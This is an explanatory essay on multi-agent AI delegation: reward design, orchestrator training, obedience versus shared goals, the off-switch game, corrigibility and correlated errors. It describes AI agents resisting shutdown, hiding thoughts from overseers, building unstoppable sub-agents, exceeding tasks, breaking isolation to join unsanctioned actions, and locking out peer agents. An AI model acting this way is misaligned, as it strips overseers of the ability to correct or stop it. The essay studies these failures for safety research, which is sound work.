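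The difference reward reduces this problem most when an agent's work is mostly independent of the others', and much less when the agents depend on each other. In the depot problem, vaccinating any children requires both the trucks and the vaccine, so each agent's difference reward is the same as G and just as hard to learn from.

No reward can remove the difficulty completely in such cases. Wolpert and Tumer show this with two agents that each choose a number, where G is the product of the two numbers. To be perfectly easy to learn from, an agent's reward would have to depend only on its own number. But raising that number increases G if the other agent's number is positive and reduces G if it is negative, so no such reward can always agree with G.

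The compromise often works well in practice. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* reports that wonderful life utility is usually far more learnable than the global reward and so usually leads to a better result for the group. Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues, in *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions*, credit difference rewards with excellent results in air traffic and robot control. They point out that the main obstacle is calculating what would have happened without the agent, which is often difficult because the designers may not know the formula for G or may not be able to see what all the agents did. They propose using a local estimate instead.

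With both difference rewards and door values, the designers work out what the supergoal requires and train the sub-agent using only the resulting numbers. This suits a sub-agent that will keep doing the job it trained for. If circumstances change after training, the sub-agent can rely only on its old habits, unless it has also learned what those numbers were for.

### Training orchestrators and their sub-agents

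Developers now train teams of language-model agents by reinforcement learning and face the same choice of rewards. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveys this work up to May 2026. Of the 84 works surveyed, 51 have a label for reward type. Ten of these use a shared reward, four use individual rewards, and fifteen, the largest group, use a hybrid. Seven reward the quality of the orchestration, such as how well the orchestrator divides the job or how much time it saves by running parts in parallel. Zhang chose the works by hand and warns that the counts don't show how common each method is in the field.

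Training an orchestrator and its sub-agents together on a shared reward brings back the problem of the 101 agents. If the final answer is wrong, every agent receives the same low reward, including those that did their part correctly. Several methods in the survey are therefore designed to assign credit to the agents that deserve it. One of them, C3, estimates how much difference individual messages between agents made, which is a difference reward for messages. Zhang found no other method in the collection that explicitly does this.

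Another method divides credit using the Shapley value from game theory. An agent's Shapley value is the amount it adds when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one by one. When both delivery agents choose the same clinic, whichever joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets a credit of ½, compared with a difference reward of 0. Shapley credits always add up to what the team achieved, but calculating them exactly takes more work because it requires estimating how every smaller version of the team would have done.

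Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, avoided the problem by training only the orchestrator. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a system called Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator creates sub-agents and gives them subtasks to work on in parallel. The sub-agents are copies of a model saved earlier in training, and they don't change while the orchestrator learns. Moonshot says it keeps them fixed because training everything together is unstable and because the final result is a poor guide to how each sub-agent did. The final answer can be right despite a sub-agent's mistake, or wrong even if some sub-agents did well.

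The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The first part rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because it otherwise easily ends up doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse". But this also encourages it to create many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly. The second part counters this by rewarding subtasks that the sub-agents finish.

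Both of these parts reward a means, which is the mistake in the three-state example. Suppose each part of the reward runs from 0 to 1, and λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.3. An orchestrator that sets pointless subtasks, has them all finished and then gives a wrong answer earns 0.6. One that works alone and is right half the time earns an average of 0.5. Moonshot deals with this by gradually reducing λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training. The extra rewards help the orchestrator discover a way of working early on, but by the end only the final result counts.

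Moonshot also limits the time a job takes by counting "critical steps". At each stage, the count includes only the orchestrator's steps and those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step and three sub-agents take 4, 6 and 20, the stage counts as 21. If the orchestrator divides the same work evenly, at 10 steps each, the stage counts as 11. Adding sub-agents therefore gains nothing unless it shortens the longest piece of work.

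During training, both the orchestrator's accuracy and its use of parallel work rose steadily. According to Kimi's announcement, the orchestrator can direct up to 100 sub-agents over as many as 1,500 steps. Zhang notes that the next version, K2.6, raised these limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. *Kimi K2.5* reports that the swarm finished jobs up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. These are the company's own figures, and a comparison with a single agent can't show whether training the sub-agents too would have worked better.

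Zhang considers Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer coding tools that run sub-agents in parallel, but they don't say in their public documents whether they train the agents to work together. Kimi's division of goals is close to the feudal one. The orchestrator learns from the result of the whole job, while the sub-agents carry out their subtasks with whatever goals their earlier training gave them.

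## Obedience and deference

Kimi's division of work between the orchestrator and its sub-agents goes well as long as the subtasks are right and don't need to change partway through. The choice between obedience and a shared supergoal matters most when something goes wrong.

An obedient sub-agent does a task only because the originating agent told it to, not because it wants the task done for its own sake. A buyer that wants 10,000 cheap doses still has a reason to buy them after the coordinating agent cancels the order. An obedient buyer stops, since the order was its only reason to buy.

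### Four cases

The table compares an obedient vaccine buyer with one that shares the supergoal and trusts its own judgement. In each case the buyer can't ask the coordinating agent anything before acting.

| Case | Obedient buyer | Buyer that shares the supergoal |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen situation: the clinic named in the order has flooded | Sends the doses there anyway | Sends them to another clinic |
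| Mistaken order: the coordinating agent types 1,000 doses instead of 10,000 | Buys 1,000 | Buys 10,000 |
| Changed order: the coordinating agent cancels because the vaccine failed a safety test, but doesn't give the reason | Cancels | Buys the vaccine anyway |
| Shutdown: the coordinating agent finds a fault in the buyer's reasoning and switches it off | Stops | Tries to finish the purchase first |

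Obedience does worse in the first two cases, where the buyer knows something the order doesn't reflect, and better in the last two, where the coordinating agent knows something the buyer doesn't.

The buyer can't easily tell the second case from the third. In both, it receives an order that, as far as it knows, will leave thousands of children unvaccinated. If it overrides every such order, it corrects the typing error but also buys the unsafe vaccine.

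A buyer that shares the supergoal doesn't have to be this sure of itself. It could take the cancellation as a sign that something is wrong with the vaccine, and cancel for the children's sake. Whether it should do so depends on how likely it is to be wrong compared with the coordinating agent.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when a robot should let a person overrule it. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but isn't sure what that is. When considering an action, it can act at once and bypass the off switch, it can switch itself off, or it can propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

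Some invented numbers show how the game works. Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. The robot's options are then worth:

- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- switching itself off: 0
- deferring to an overseer who never errs: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring works better for the robot because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot shares the person's goal and learns from the person's decision whether the action is good, so it doesn't need a separate rule about obeying.

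Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong choice 40% of the time. She lets a good action through with probability 0.6 and a bad one with probability 0.4, so deferring is worth:

0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2

The robot gets exactly that by acting at once, so it no longer has a reason to wait. If she errs more often, the robot does better to bypass her.

When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, a robot that leans towards acting should defer if the overseer's chance of erring is lower than the chance that the robot's plan is bad. A robot that is 60% sure its plan is good should defer to an overseer who errs up to 40% of the time, but one that is 95% sure should defer only if she errs less than 5% of the time.

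Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general result for an overseer who never errs. Deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. But the advantage can be tiny. A robot that is 99.9% sure of its plan gets 9.98 by acting and 9.99 by deferring. The game has no penalty for waiting, but in practice even a short delay could lower the payoff by more than 0.01.

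The robot also has to treat the off switch as a source of information. If lightning had an even chance of switching it off, whatever the action was worth, waiting would be worth half of 2, or 1, and the robot would do better to protect itself. Ignoring a person can be right for the same reason. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it should do, and the toddler can't judge whether it is driving badly, so the car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

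The paper models adults as making most of their mistakes when little is at stake. Under this model, an overseer who errs 40% of the time when the gain or loss is 10 would err less than 2% when it is 100. That would make deferring most worthwhile for the largest decisions. Real overseers may not fit this model, because large decisions are often harder to judge.

Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot doubt everything, because a robot that has no idea what the person wants can't choose a sensible action to propose. The loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance in which the robot must be uncertain enough not to resist being switched off, but not so uncertain that it becomes useless.

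Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model is limited because the robot in the game can learn about its goal only from the person's decision. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself. The vaccine buyer has other sources, since it can phone the clinics, and each call makes it surer of its plan and so less willing to defer. It should still defer if the coordinating agent may know facts that the clinics don't, such as the result of a safety test.

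### When a robot should disobey

The off-switch game involves a single decision, whereas *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a long series of orders from the same person. The robot and the person want the same outcome, but only the person knows what makes an outcome good, and the person sometimes orders the wrong thing. The paper compares a robot that follows every order with one that uses the orders to estimate what the person wants and then does whatever scores best on that estimate.

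An invented example shows how the second robot can do better than the person instructing it. Suppose a coordinating agent tells a buyer each week which of two suppliers to use. The same supplier is always better, but the agent picks it only 70% of the time, and its mistakes are random. An obedient buyer is right 70% of the time. A buyer that watches nine orders and then always uses the supplier named most often is right about 90% of the time, but it ignores about one in three of the later orders.

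Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable. They define a robot's autonomy advantage as the extra reward it earns compared with following every order, so a robot that never disobeys has an autonomy advantage of zero. A robot that makes the best possible use of its evidence does at least as well on average as an obedient one, and it should obey every order only if the person never errs.

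In their simulations, the robot chose among ten actions, each described by ten features. As it learned, its advantage grew and its obedience fell, until it followed an order only when the order was the best option. People who made more mistakes left more room for improvement, but the robot took longer to learn from them because their orders were less informative.

All of this assumes that the robot has an accurate picture of what people might want. When the researchers tested robots whose picture left out some features that mattered to the person, the robots disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that followed every order. In the vaccine errand, suppose the buyer considers price and delivery time but has no concept of storage temperature. The coordinating agent keeps telling it to buy the more expensive vaccine, which arrives no sooner. The buyer can't think of a preference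 that would explain these orders, decides they are mistakes, and buys Offer A.

Extra features did much less harm. A robot that considered irrelevant features as well as the right ones obeyed more than it needed to, because it could more often find a reason why an order might make sense. It still did better than a robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to give the robot too many features rather than too few.

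They also found a way for a robot to detect that its model of a person's preferences is missing features. The robot estimates which preferences are most likely to have produced the orders it has seen. If it has seen only one order, it will follow that order unless no preferences it can represent would make the order the best choice. It can therefore obey every order during a trial period and check whether it would have followed each one if it had seen only that order. If it often wouldn't have, its model is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the ordinary version when features were missing, and just as well when they weren't.

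Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience. Their experiments used simulated people with fixed preferences, who made random mistakes according to a simple formula. Random mistakes are the easiest kind for a robot to correct. But if the coordinating agent orders the wrong vaccine every week because of a false belief, the buying agent will wrongly infer that the coordinating agent prefers that vaccine.

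### Correction that reaches every sub-agent

Switching off an agent doesn't necessarily stop the sub-agents it has created. If a sub-agent that buys vaccines obeys only the coordinating agent that created it, it may go on buying after people shut the coordinating agent down. It may also ignore those people if the coordinating agent tells it to. Having each sub-agent obey the agent that created it is therefore not enough to keep the whole system under human control.

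Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction. They require at least four things of it:

- It lets its programmers change it or switch it off, and preferably helps them.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures that break, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems.

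The fourth requirement means a corrigible agent can create new agents only if they are corrigible too. According to Arbital, an agent that hands part of its thinking to something outside itself should also want the larger system to stay corrigible.

Soares and colleagues then looked for a set of goals that would make an agent behave like this. They gave it a normal goal to pursue until somebody presses the shutdown button, and the goal of shutting down after that. If shutting down scores too low compared with the normal goal, the agent has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and if it scores too high, the agent has a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming.

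They tried to fix this with a version of a technique by Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, called utility indifference. It adds a correction to the agent's score when somebody presses the button:

correction = expected normal score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does

The agent then expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, so it has no reason to try to influence the decision. It also shuts down when somebody presses the button.

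However, the correction removes any reason to build sub-agents that shut down. The paper's example is an agent that writes the software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose making the machines respond to the shutdown button delays the project slightly, which lowers the normal score from 100 to 99. Machines that keep running after a shutdown are dangerous, so building them gives a shutdown score of −1,000. These numbers are invented, but the formula is the paper's.

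| | Machines that stop | Machines that don't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Normal score if nobody presses the button | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score if somebody does | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses the button | 99 | 100 |

The correction fully compensates the agent for the damage the machines would do, so the agent builds machines that don't stop, however large the damage. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent won't make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that its sub-agents obey a shutdown command. Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles.

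The formula has another flaw. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches the toss, its expected score is 5. If it first builds a small arm that presses its own shutdown button on tails, its expected score rises to 10, because the formula counts only the cases where the button isn't pressed, and in all of those the coin lands heads. An agent like this might shut itself down whenever it gets bad news.

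It is also unclear how much effort an agent should put into keeping its sub-agents correctable. An agent told to do this above all else could waste huge resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut everything down. The meaning of "shut down" also depends on the job. Stopping a crane immediately could endanger people nearby, and switching off a refrigerated lorry carrying vaccines would spoil them.

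Soares and colleagues also doubt a simpler remedy, which is to penalise the agent for deceiving people or building sub-agents without off switches. They argue that an agent that still had a reason to deceive would look for deceptions that the penalty didn't cover. They compare such a penalty to trying to fix a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerator to it.

The other remedy is to make the agent uncertain about its goal, as in the off-switch game. But an agent might be uncertain about what satisfies people while remaining certain that it should maximise their inner satisfaction. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. The robot in the off-switch game avoids this problem only if its uncertainty covers the mistake its designers made. The robots with missing features in the experiments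 by Milli and colleagues had the same weakness.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) proposes a way to convert a goal into one that accepts updates. A modified version extends corrigibility to any new agents a corrigible agent creates, and to the agents those create in turn. In two experiments in small simulated grids (gridworlds), agents learned corrigible goals and behaved as intended. A team of language-model agents would be a much harder test.

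These results also affect the choice to share a supergoal. If the originating agent accepts correction because its supergoal includes doing so, a sub-agent with a faithful copy of that goal will accept correction too. But if the originating agent's designers added an off switch separately, copying the supergoal won't give the sub-agent that switch.

### Unity of will

Yudkowsky, who later co-wrote *Corrigibility*, was more hopeful in 2001. He argued that an AI able to rewrite itself would eventually discard any rule that its own goals gave it no reason to keep, so safeguards would need its consent. He thought a Friendly AI would consent, because people and the AI could agree on how far to trust it if both judged it as they would a third party. He called this agreement "unity of will".

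If someone asks a Friendly AI whether another AI that is new and untested needs safeguards, it will probably say yes. If it then looks at its own code and finds that it is just as new and untested, it should conclude that it needs safeguards too. A safeguard might reduce the value a sound AI produces by 1 unit and prevent 100 units of harm from a faulty one. If the AI thinks there is a 5% chance that it is faulty, the expected loss is 0.95 units and the expected benefit is 5, so it should accept the safeguard.

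One of Yudkowsky's safeguards is that the AI should never hide its thoughts or actions from its programmers. They need to see its mistakes to correct them, and the corrections make it better at achieving its own goal. He also suggests recording its thoughts in readable form, in storage it can't alter. If the AI decided to hide something, the record would show that decision before the AI could act on it.

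He accepts that hiding something could occasionally be right, such as when a programmer is about to make a serious mistake. But a faulty AI could reach the same conclusion by the same reasoning. Suppose that out of 1,000 AIs, 50 become faulty and wrongly decide to hide something, while 10 face a programmer's mistake and rightly decide to hide something. An AI that knows only that it has decided to hide something then has a 10 in 60 chance of being right. It does better to rule out hiding before it knows which kind of case it will face. The same argument applies to the vaccine buyer that can't tell a mistaken order from a well-founded one.

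Yudkowsky thinks a young AI that believes its programmers' decision is wrong should object as strongly as it can, then follow the decision. Programmers make mistakes, but a young AI has less common sense than they do, and a more mature AI can later correct most human errors. He finds it hard to imagine a catastrophic mistake that a young AI would notice but well-meaning people would still make after hearing its objections.

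This argument is weaker for sub-agents. It relies on the programmers being more competent than the AI, while an orchestrator and its sub-agents may be copies of the same model. If they are, a sub-agent has no general reason to trust the orchestrator's judgement over its own. It may still have a good reason to do so in a particular case, because the orchestrator sees reports from the other sub-agents.

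The agreement is also temporary, since the AI defers only while it believes people judge better than it does. And it depends on the AI recognising that it may be faulty. Soares and colleagues wrote in 2015 that nobody was close to formally describing what it would mean for an agent to understand this about itself.

### Following instructions as a target

Designers could instead make following instructions the AI's main aim. They might then not have to specify all of human value first, which Nayebi (2026) describes as an attraction of corrigibility. An AI built around a mistaken description of what is good for people may defend the mistake, whereas designers can tell an AI that follows instructions to stop.

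There is also a commercial reason for this. People who pay for an AI system usually want it to work on their own problems. A customer who needs to file a tax return wouldn't want the assistant to work on malaria instead, even if that did more good. Companies do hold products to wider standards that limit how they serve users. Search engines, for example, filter out some material that users want. But a search engine's purpose is still to serve its users.

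Following instructions well still takes judgement, because instructions leave gaps, as the vaccine order did. An AI can explain how it understands an order and check before acting, but it needs some idea of the order's purpose to know which gaps it should ask about.

A more serious objection is that an instruction-following AI is only as safe as the people who instruct it. If many people controlled very powerful AI systems, one person might order a system to seize power before a rival's system could. Giving control to a few people lowers that risk but makes everyone else depend on them. If designers managed to give an AI good goals of its own, it could refuse an order to seize power.

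Obedience can also make an AI less useful as an adviser. When a question has no answer that can be checked quickly, such as whether a plan for controlling a future AI will work, an AI that aims to satisfy whoever asks may tell them what they hope to hear. An AI that cares whether the plan works has a reason to give them bad news, as long as it isn't punished for doing so.

Sharing goals, the alternative to obedience, may also not be possible. People's values change with their experiences, so there may be no single set of human values for an AI to share. This is a problem for an AI meant to serve all of humanity, but much less of a problem for a sub-agent with a supergoal as specific as the one in the vaccine errand.

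A vaccine buyer could be partly obedient and partly independent. Its designers could let the supergoal guide how it interprets orders and when it objects, but make it accept every cancellation and shutdown. This buyer would redirect the doses from the flooded clinic and question the order for 1,000. It would also drop the unsafe vaccine and stop when the coordinating agent switched it off. If the coordinating agent cancelled by mistake, the buyer could only object, and the children would go without vaccine.

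Such a buyer has to combine a supergoal with a shutdown rule and pass both on to any sub-agents it has. The agent on the building site also had a goal and a shutdown rule, but it built machines that nobody could stop.

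## Shared errors and lost checks

People can switch off a campaign that is going wrong only if somebody notices the problem. Sharing a supergoal can make the problem less likely to be noticed, because a sub-agent that receives the supergoal also receives any mistake in it.

### A mistake in the supergoal

Suppose somebody recorded the coordinating agent's supergoal as "as many doses given as possible" when they meant "as many children vaccinated as possible". Each child still needs only one dose. The campaign has 9,500 usable doses and 900 hours of nurses' time. A nurse needs six minutes to vaccinate a child who lives near a clinic and twelve minutes, including travel, for a child in a remote village. Only 4,000 children live near a clinic.

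| | Goal: doses given | Goal: children vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Doses for children near a clinic | 9,000 | 4,000 |
| Doses for children in remote villages | 0 | 2,500 |
| Total doses given | 9,000 | 6,500 |
| Children vaccinated | 4,000 | 6,500 |

Under the mistaken goal, the nearest children get 5,000 doses they don't need, and the remote villages get none. The sub-agent that plans the routes leaves out the villages, and the one that books appointments invites the same children back. Neither has a reason to report the problem, because both have the mistaken goal. The campaign looks like a success because it gives 9,000 doses instead of 6,500.

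A narrow instruction can stop such an error from spreading. A booking agent told to give every child on the register one appointment would not invite anyone twice, whatever the coordinating agent's goals were. If the booking agent's own instruction were wrong, the error would affect only the bookings.

But a coordinating agent with a mistaken goal may also write mistaken instructions, and then the division of work hides the error. The buyer gets good vaccine, the drivers arrive on time and the nurses use every dose, so each can truthfully report having done the job. None has a reason to ask how many different children got vaccinated.

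Sharing the supergoal therefore helps sub-agents catch errors in their instructions, but not errors in the supergoal. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign has ten instructions, each with a 5% chance of an error that prevents 500 vaccinations, and a supergoal with a 2% chance of an error that prevents 2,500. If sharing the supergoal lets sub-agents catch every bad instruction, it saves an average of 250 vaccinations per campaign. Errors in the supergoal prevent an average of 50, and narrow instructions would have avoided only some of that loss.

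Sharing the supergoal does much better on average. However, bad instructions usually differ between campaigns, while a copied supergoal is the same in all of them. If 100 campaigns copy a mistaken supergoal, they all fail in the same way and together lose 250,000 vaccinations.

### Reviewers who make the same mistake

Suppose three reviewers check the campaign's plans, and each misses 10% of the faulty ones. If their errors are independent, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the faulty plans. If all their errors come from one shared mistake, they miss the same 10%, so the second and third reviewers add nothing.

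Partly shared mistakes are nearly as bad as fully shared ones. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10% of faults, and half of each reviewer's misses come from a mistake they all make, while the rest are independent. All three then miss about 5% of faults, which is 50 times the rate for fully independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers of the same kind can't bring the rate below 5%.

Reviewers who judge plans by the number of doses given will always approve repeat doses. A clerk who counts the different names on the register would find the problem, even without knowing what the campaign was for. This check works because its standard doesn't come from the supergoal.

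*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits a more general theory of such failures to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who studied decision-makers that all use the same scoring rule. Each may do better by adopting the rule, but they then fail on the same cases, and the overall result can be worse than if they had used noisier, independent judgements.

### How often AI agents err together

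Language-model agents can make very similar mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten agents running on the same small model bet on which of two answers to a question was correct. The correlation between two agents' errors was about 0.70, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent forecasters:

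effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

For ten agents this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70), or about 1.4. The number can't exceed 1 / 0.70, also about 1.4, however many agents join. In the experiment, accuracy stayed roughly flat between 5 and 40 agents and was no better than a single agent's.

These agents shared a model as well as a goal, so the result doesn't show which of the two made their errors alike. Another part of the study comes closer to answering this. Begin and colleagues compared versions of a model before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the answers its trainers prefer. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in one 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a 70-billion-parameter version, whose accuracy also rose, from 68% to 78%. Training agents towards the same preferences can therefore make each one more accurate but worse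 at checking the others.

In the same study, giving the ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. Mixing two models reduced it to about 0.40, but even then ten agents were worth only a little more than two independent ones. All the questions had two possible answers, and many concerned popular misconceptions, which may have made the errors more alike than they would be in other work.

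Using models from different companies may not be enough to prevent shared errors either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions. Similar training data is one possible cause.

Some of this agreement would appear even between unrelated agents. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models may agree more often than chance predicts because both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. Suppose everyone gets half the questions right, and two agents guess independently at the rest, with a 50% chance of being right each time. Their errors then have a correlation of about 0.33. A fault that every reviewer misses does the same damage to a campaign whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause, since giving reviewers different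 goals won't help if the fault is simply hard to see.

Agents can also make the same choice at the same moment. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents that started building a game together. Eighteen of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents sharing a computer system with limited capacity all began submitting jobs as fast as they could. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other even though their operators meant to isolate them, and about 700 of them joined the same unsanctioned action.

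A common goal doesn't guarantee that a group will use what its members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, which favoured the right option when combined. Groups using Anthropic's Mythos 5 model chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups using the other models tested. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. The members of each group wanted the same thing, but most groups settled on the apparent consensus before the decisive facts had any effect.

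### Going beyond the task

A buyer instructed to order 10,000 doses is finished once it has bought them, but a buyer whose goal is to get as many children as possible vaccinated can always do more. After spending its $60,000 on Offer B, it could order another 1,000 doses on credit for $6,000 and expect to reach 950 more children. It could also take money from the clean-water budget, or keep working after the coordinating agent has finished with it. These actions exceed the buyer's limited task but serve its open-ended goal, so they aren't malfunctions.

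Designers can reduce the conflict by limiting the supergoal, for example to vaccinating at least 9,000 children. This removes most of the reason to overspend, though the buyer may still have reason to buy extra doses to lower the risk of missing the target.

The designers can also limit what the buyer is able to do. If the bank refuses any payment above $60,000, the buyer can't make one, whatever its goal. A limit inside the buyer's own goals is less reliable. If the designers make overspending count the same as losing 500 vaccinations, the buyer will still order the extra doses, because 950 is more than 500.

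Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes limits that fall between these two. One is an "artificial conscience", a separate module inside an AI that blocks unacceptable actions the AI is considering. He also imagines companies giving AI agents tasks together with side-constraints, such as "don't break the law". In his scenario, competition weakens these constraints, because an agent that only has to avoid getting caught has more options than one that must always obey the law. Hendrycks calls the scenario speculative, but any limit that costs the agent's owner money, including a spending limit, has the same weakness.

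Separate permissions address much of the worry, and designers need them for narrow sub-agents too. The AI that turned the solar system into computer hardware had a narrow goal and nothing to stop it. But permissions can't settle everything, because a buyer that is free to redirect vaccine from a flooded clinic can also redirect it when it shouldn't. A buyer whose goal covers every additional child also has a continuing reason to look for gaps in its limits, while one with a narrow order has no such reason once the order is complete.

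### Trusting a more capable successor

An originating agent can check a purchase by looking at both offers, but to check a more capable successor, it would have to predict what the successor will do. An agent that could predict this would hardly need the successor.

Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem to planning a drive to an unfamiliar city. A driver chooses the route beforehand but trusts their future self to work out the small movements. An agent likewise needs to trust that a successor will use its intelligence to pursue the agent's goals, without knowing exactly how. Demski and Garrabrant call this Vingean reflection.

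In 2013, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied a version of the problem in which an agent builds a successor, which builds another, and so on. An agent "tiles" if each generation preserves the goals and reasoning of the one before. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes the simplest setting, in which all the agents reason from the same axioms and trusting a successor means being able to prove that its conclusions will be true.

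A theorem by the logician Martin Löb gets in the way. The difficulty arises in five steps:

1. The agent takes an action only if it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe.
2. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It doesn't know which actions the successor will take, only that the successor will have a proof that each one is safe.
3. To approve the successor, it has to prove that any action its axioms prove safe really is safe.
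4. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P.
5. Let P be "this action is safe". An agent that could prove the statement in step 3 for every action could then prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones.

An agent that trusts its own reasoning in this general way is therefore inconsistent, and a consistent agent can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does. This problem, called the Löbian obstacle, arises even when the successor has a perfect copy of the supergoal, because the agent still can't prove that the successor's reasoning is sound.

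An agent could avoid the obstacle by building a successor with weaker axioms, which it may be able to prove sound. But the successor would have to do the same, so each generation could prove less than the last.

Trusting successors without proof leads to a different problem, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button eventually, but it doesn't matter when. Today it can leave the job to tomorrow's version of itself, which it trusts to ensure the button gets pressed. Every later version reasons the same way, so none of them ever presses it.

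In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant wrote that the positive results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which accept any option that is good enough. They doubted that quantilisers would tile, meaning that they would build agents that work the same way they do. A quantiliser chooses at random from, say, the best 1% of a set of trusted actions, because an error may have produced the highest score. It has no special reason to build agents with the same limit, so designers who limit an orchestrator this way would have to limit its sub-agents separately.

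Other researchers have reached firmer conclusions by assuming more. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that, under its assumptions, the best policies for an agent that can rewrite itself essentially don't change its goals or behaviour. One assumption is that the agent's beliefs and values don't depend on the modifications it makes. The result supports goal-content integrity, but it concerns agents that choose optimally, so it doesn't show how a limited agent should judge a successor it can't predict.

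A 2025 theorem by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport has a similar limit. It shows that an agent will never strictly prefer to modify itself if its beliefs are coherent and it already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. An agent that knew this much could predict its successor, so the assumption removes much of the original difficulty. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken that assumption. If the agent's estimate of its future choices is off by a small amount, its possible preference for modifying itself grows by no more than that amount. The agent will tile in the end only if this error shrinks to zero as the agent learns, which the argument doesn't guarantee.

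The general question remains open. *Seeking Collaborators* phrases it as "when can one intelligence trust another?" and applies it both to people trusting AI systems and to AI systems trusting each other. According to *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the research training programme MATS, Demski is currently studying when one idealised reasoner that learns over time should trust another. One reasoner represents human scientific progress and the other represents progress by AI.

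Most delegation can go ahead before this question is settled. *Solving coordination won't solve alignment* points out that an orchestrator often hands work to copies of itself, which are no more intelligent than it is. The copies can behave differently because they have seen different things, but ordinary monitoring can handle this. The hard case is an AI that builds something smarter than itself. The essay adds that an AI that merely follows instructions would build such a successor when told to, without caring whether anyone could trust it. An AI that cared about its supergoal would at least have a reason to check whether the successor could be trusted.

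### Sub-agents with goals of their own

An originating agent with the right supergoal may still fail to get it carried out, which Hendrycks calls goal subordination. One of the two causes he gives is conflict between agents' goals. Delegation can lead to such conflict when a goal is split into parts that don't add up to the whole. It can also do so when the agents that receive the parts have other goals, such as preserving themselves or gaining influence, and work against the agent that depends on them.

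His examples come mostly from human organisations and biology. In 2010, the US Department of Agriculture encouraged Americans to eat more cheese to help the dairy industry, while the Food and Drug Administration encouraged them to eat less saturated fat, which meant less cheese. In companies, a department that exists to help the chief executive has its own reasons to survive and to make the rest of the company need it. Gut bacteria help people digest food, but when antibiotics kill their competitors, some multiply out of control and make their host ill.

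The cheese campaigns are an argument for sharing the larger goal, since each agency was doing its own job well. Anthropic found a more hostile conflict of this kind among AI agents. It told three copies of the same model to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language, and didn't tell them about each other. They soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began locking each other out and stopping each other's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, but with two older models, most ended by force or never settled. A common goal of producing one working program would have given the agents a reason to agree on a language.

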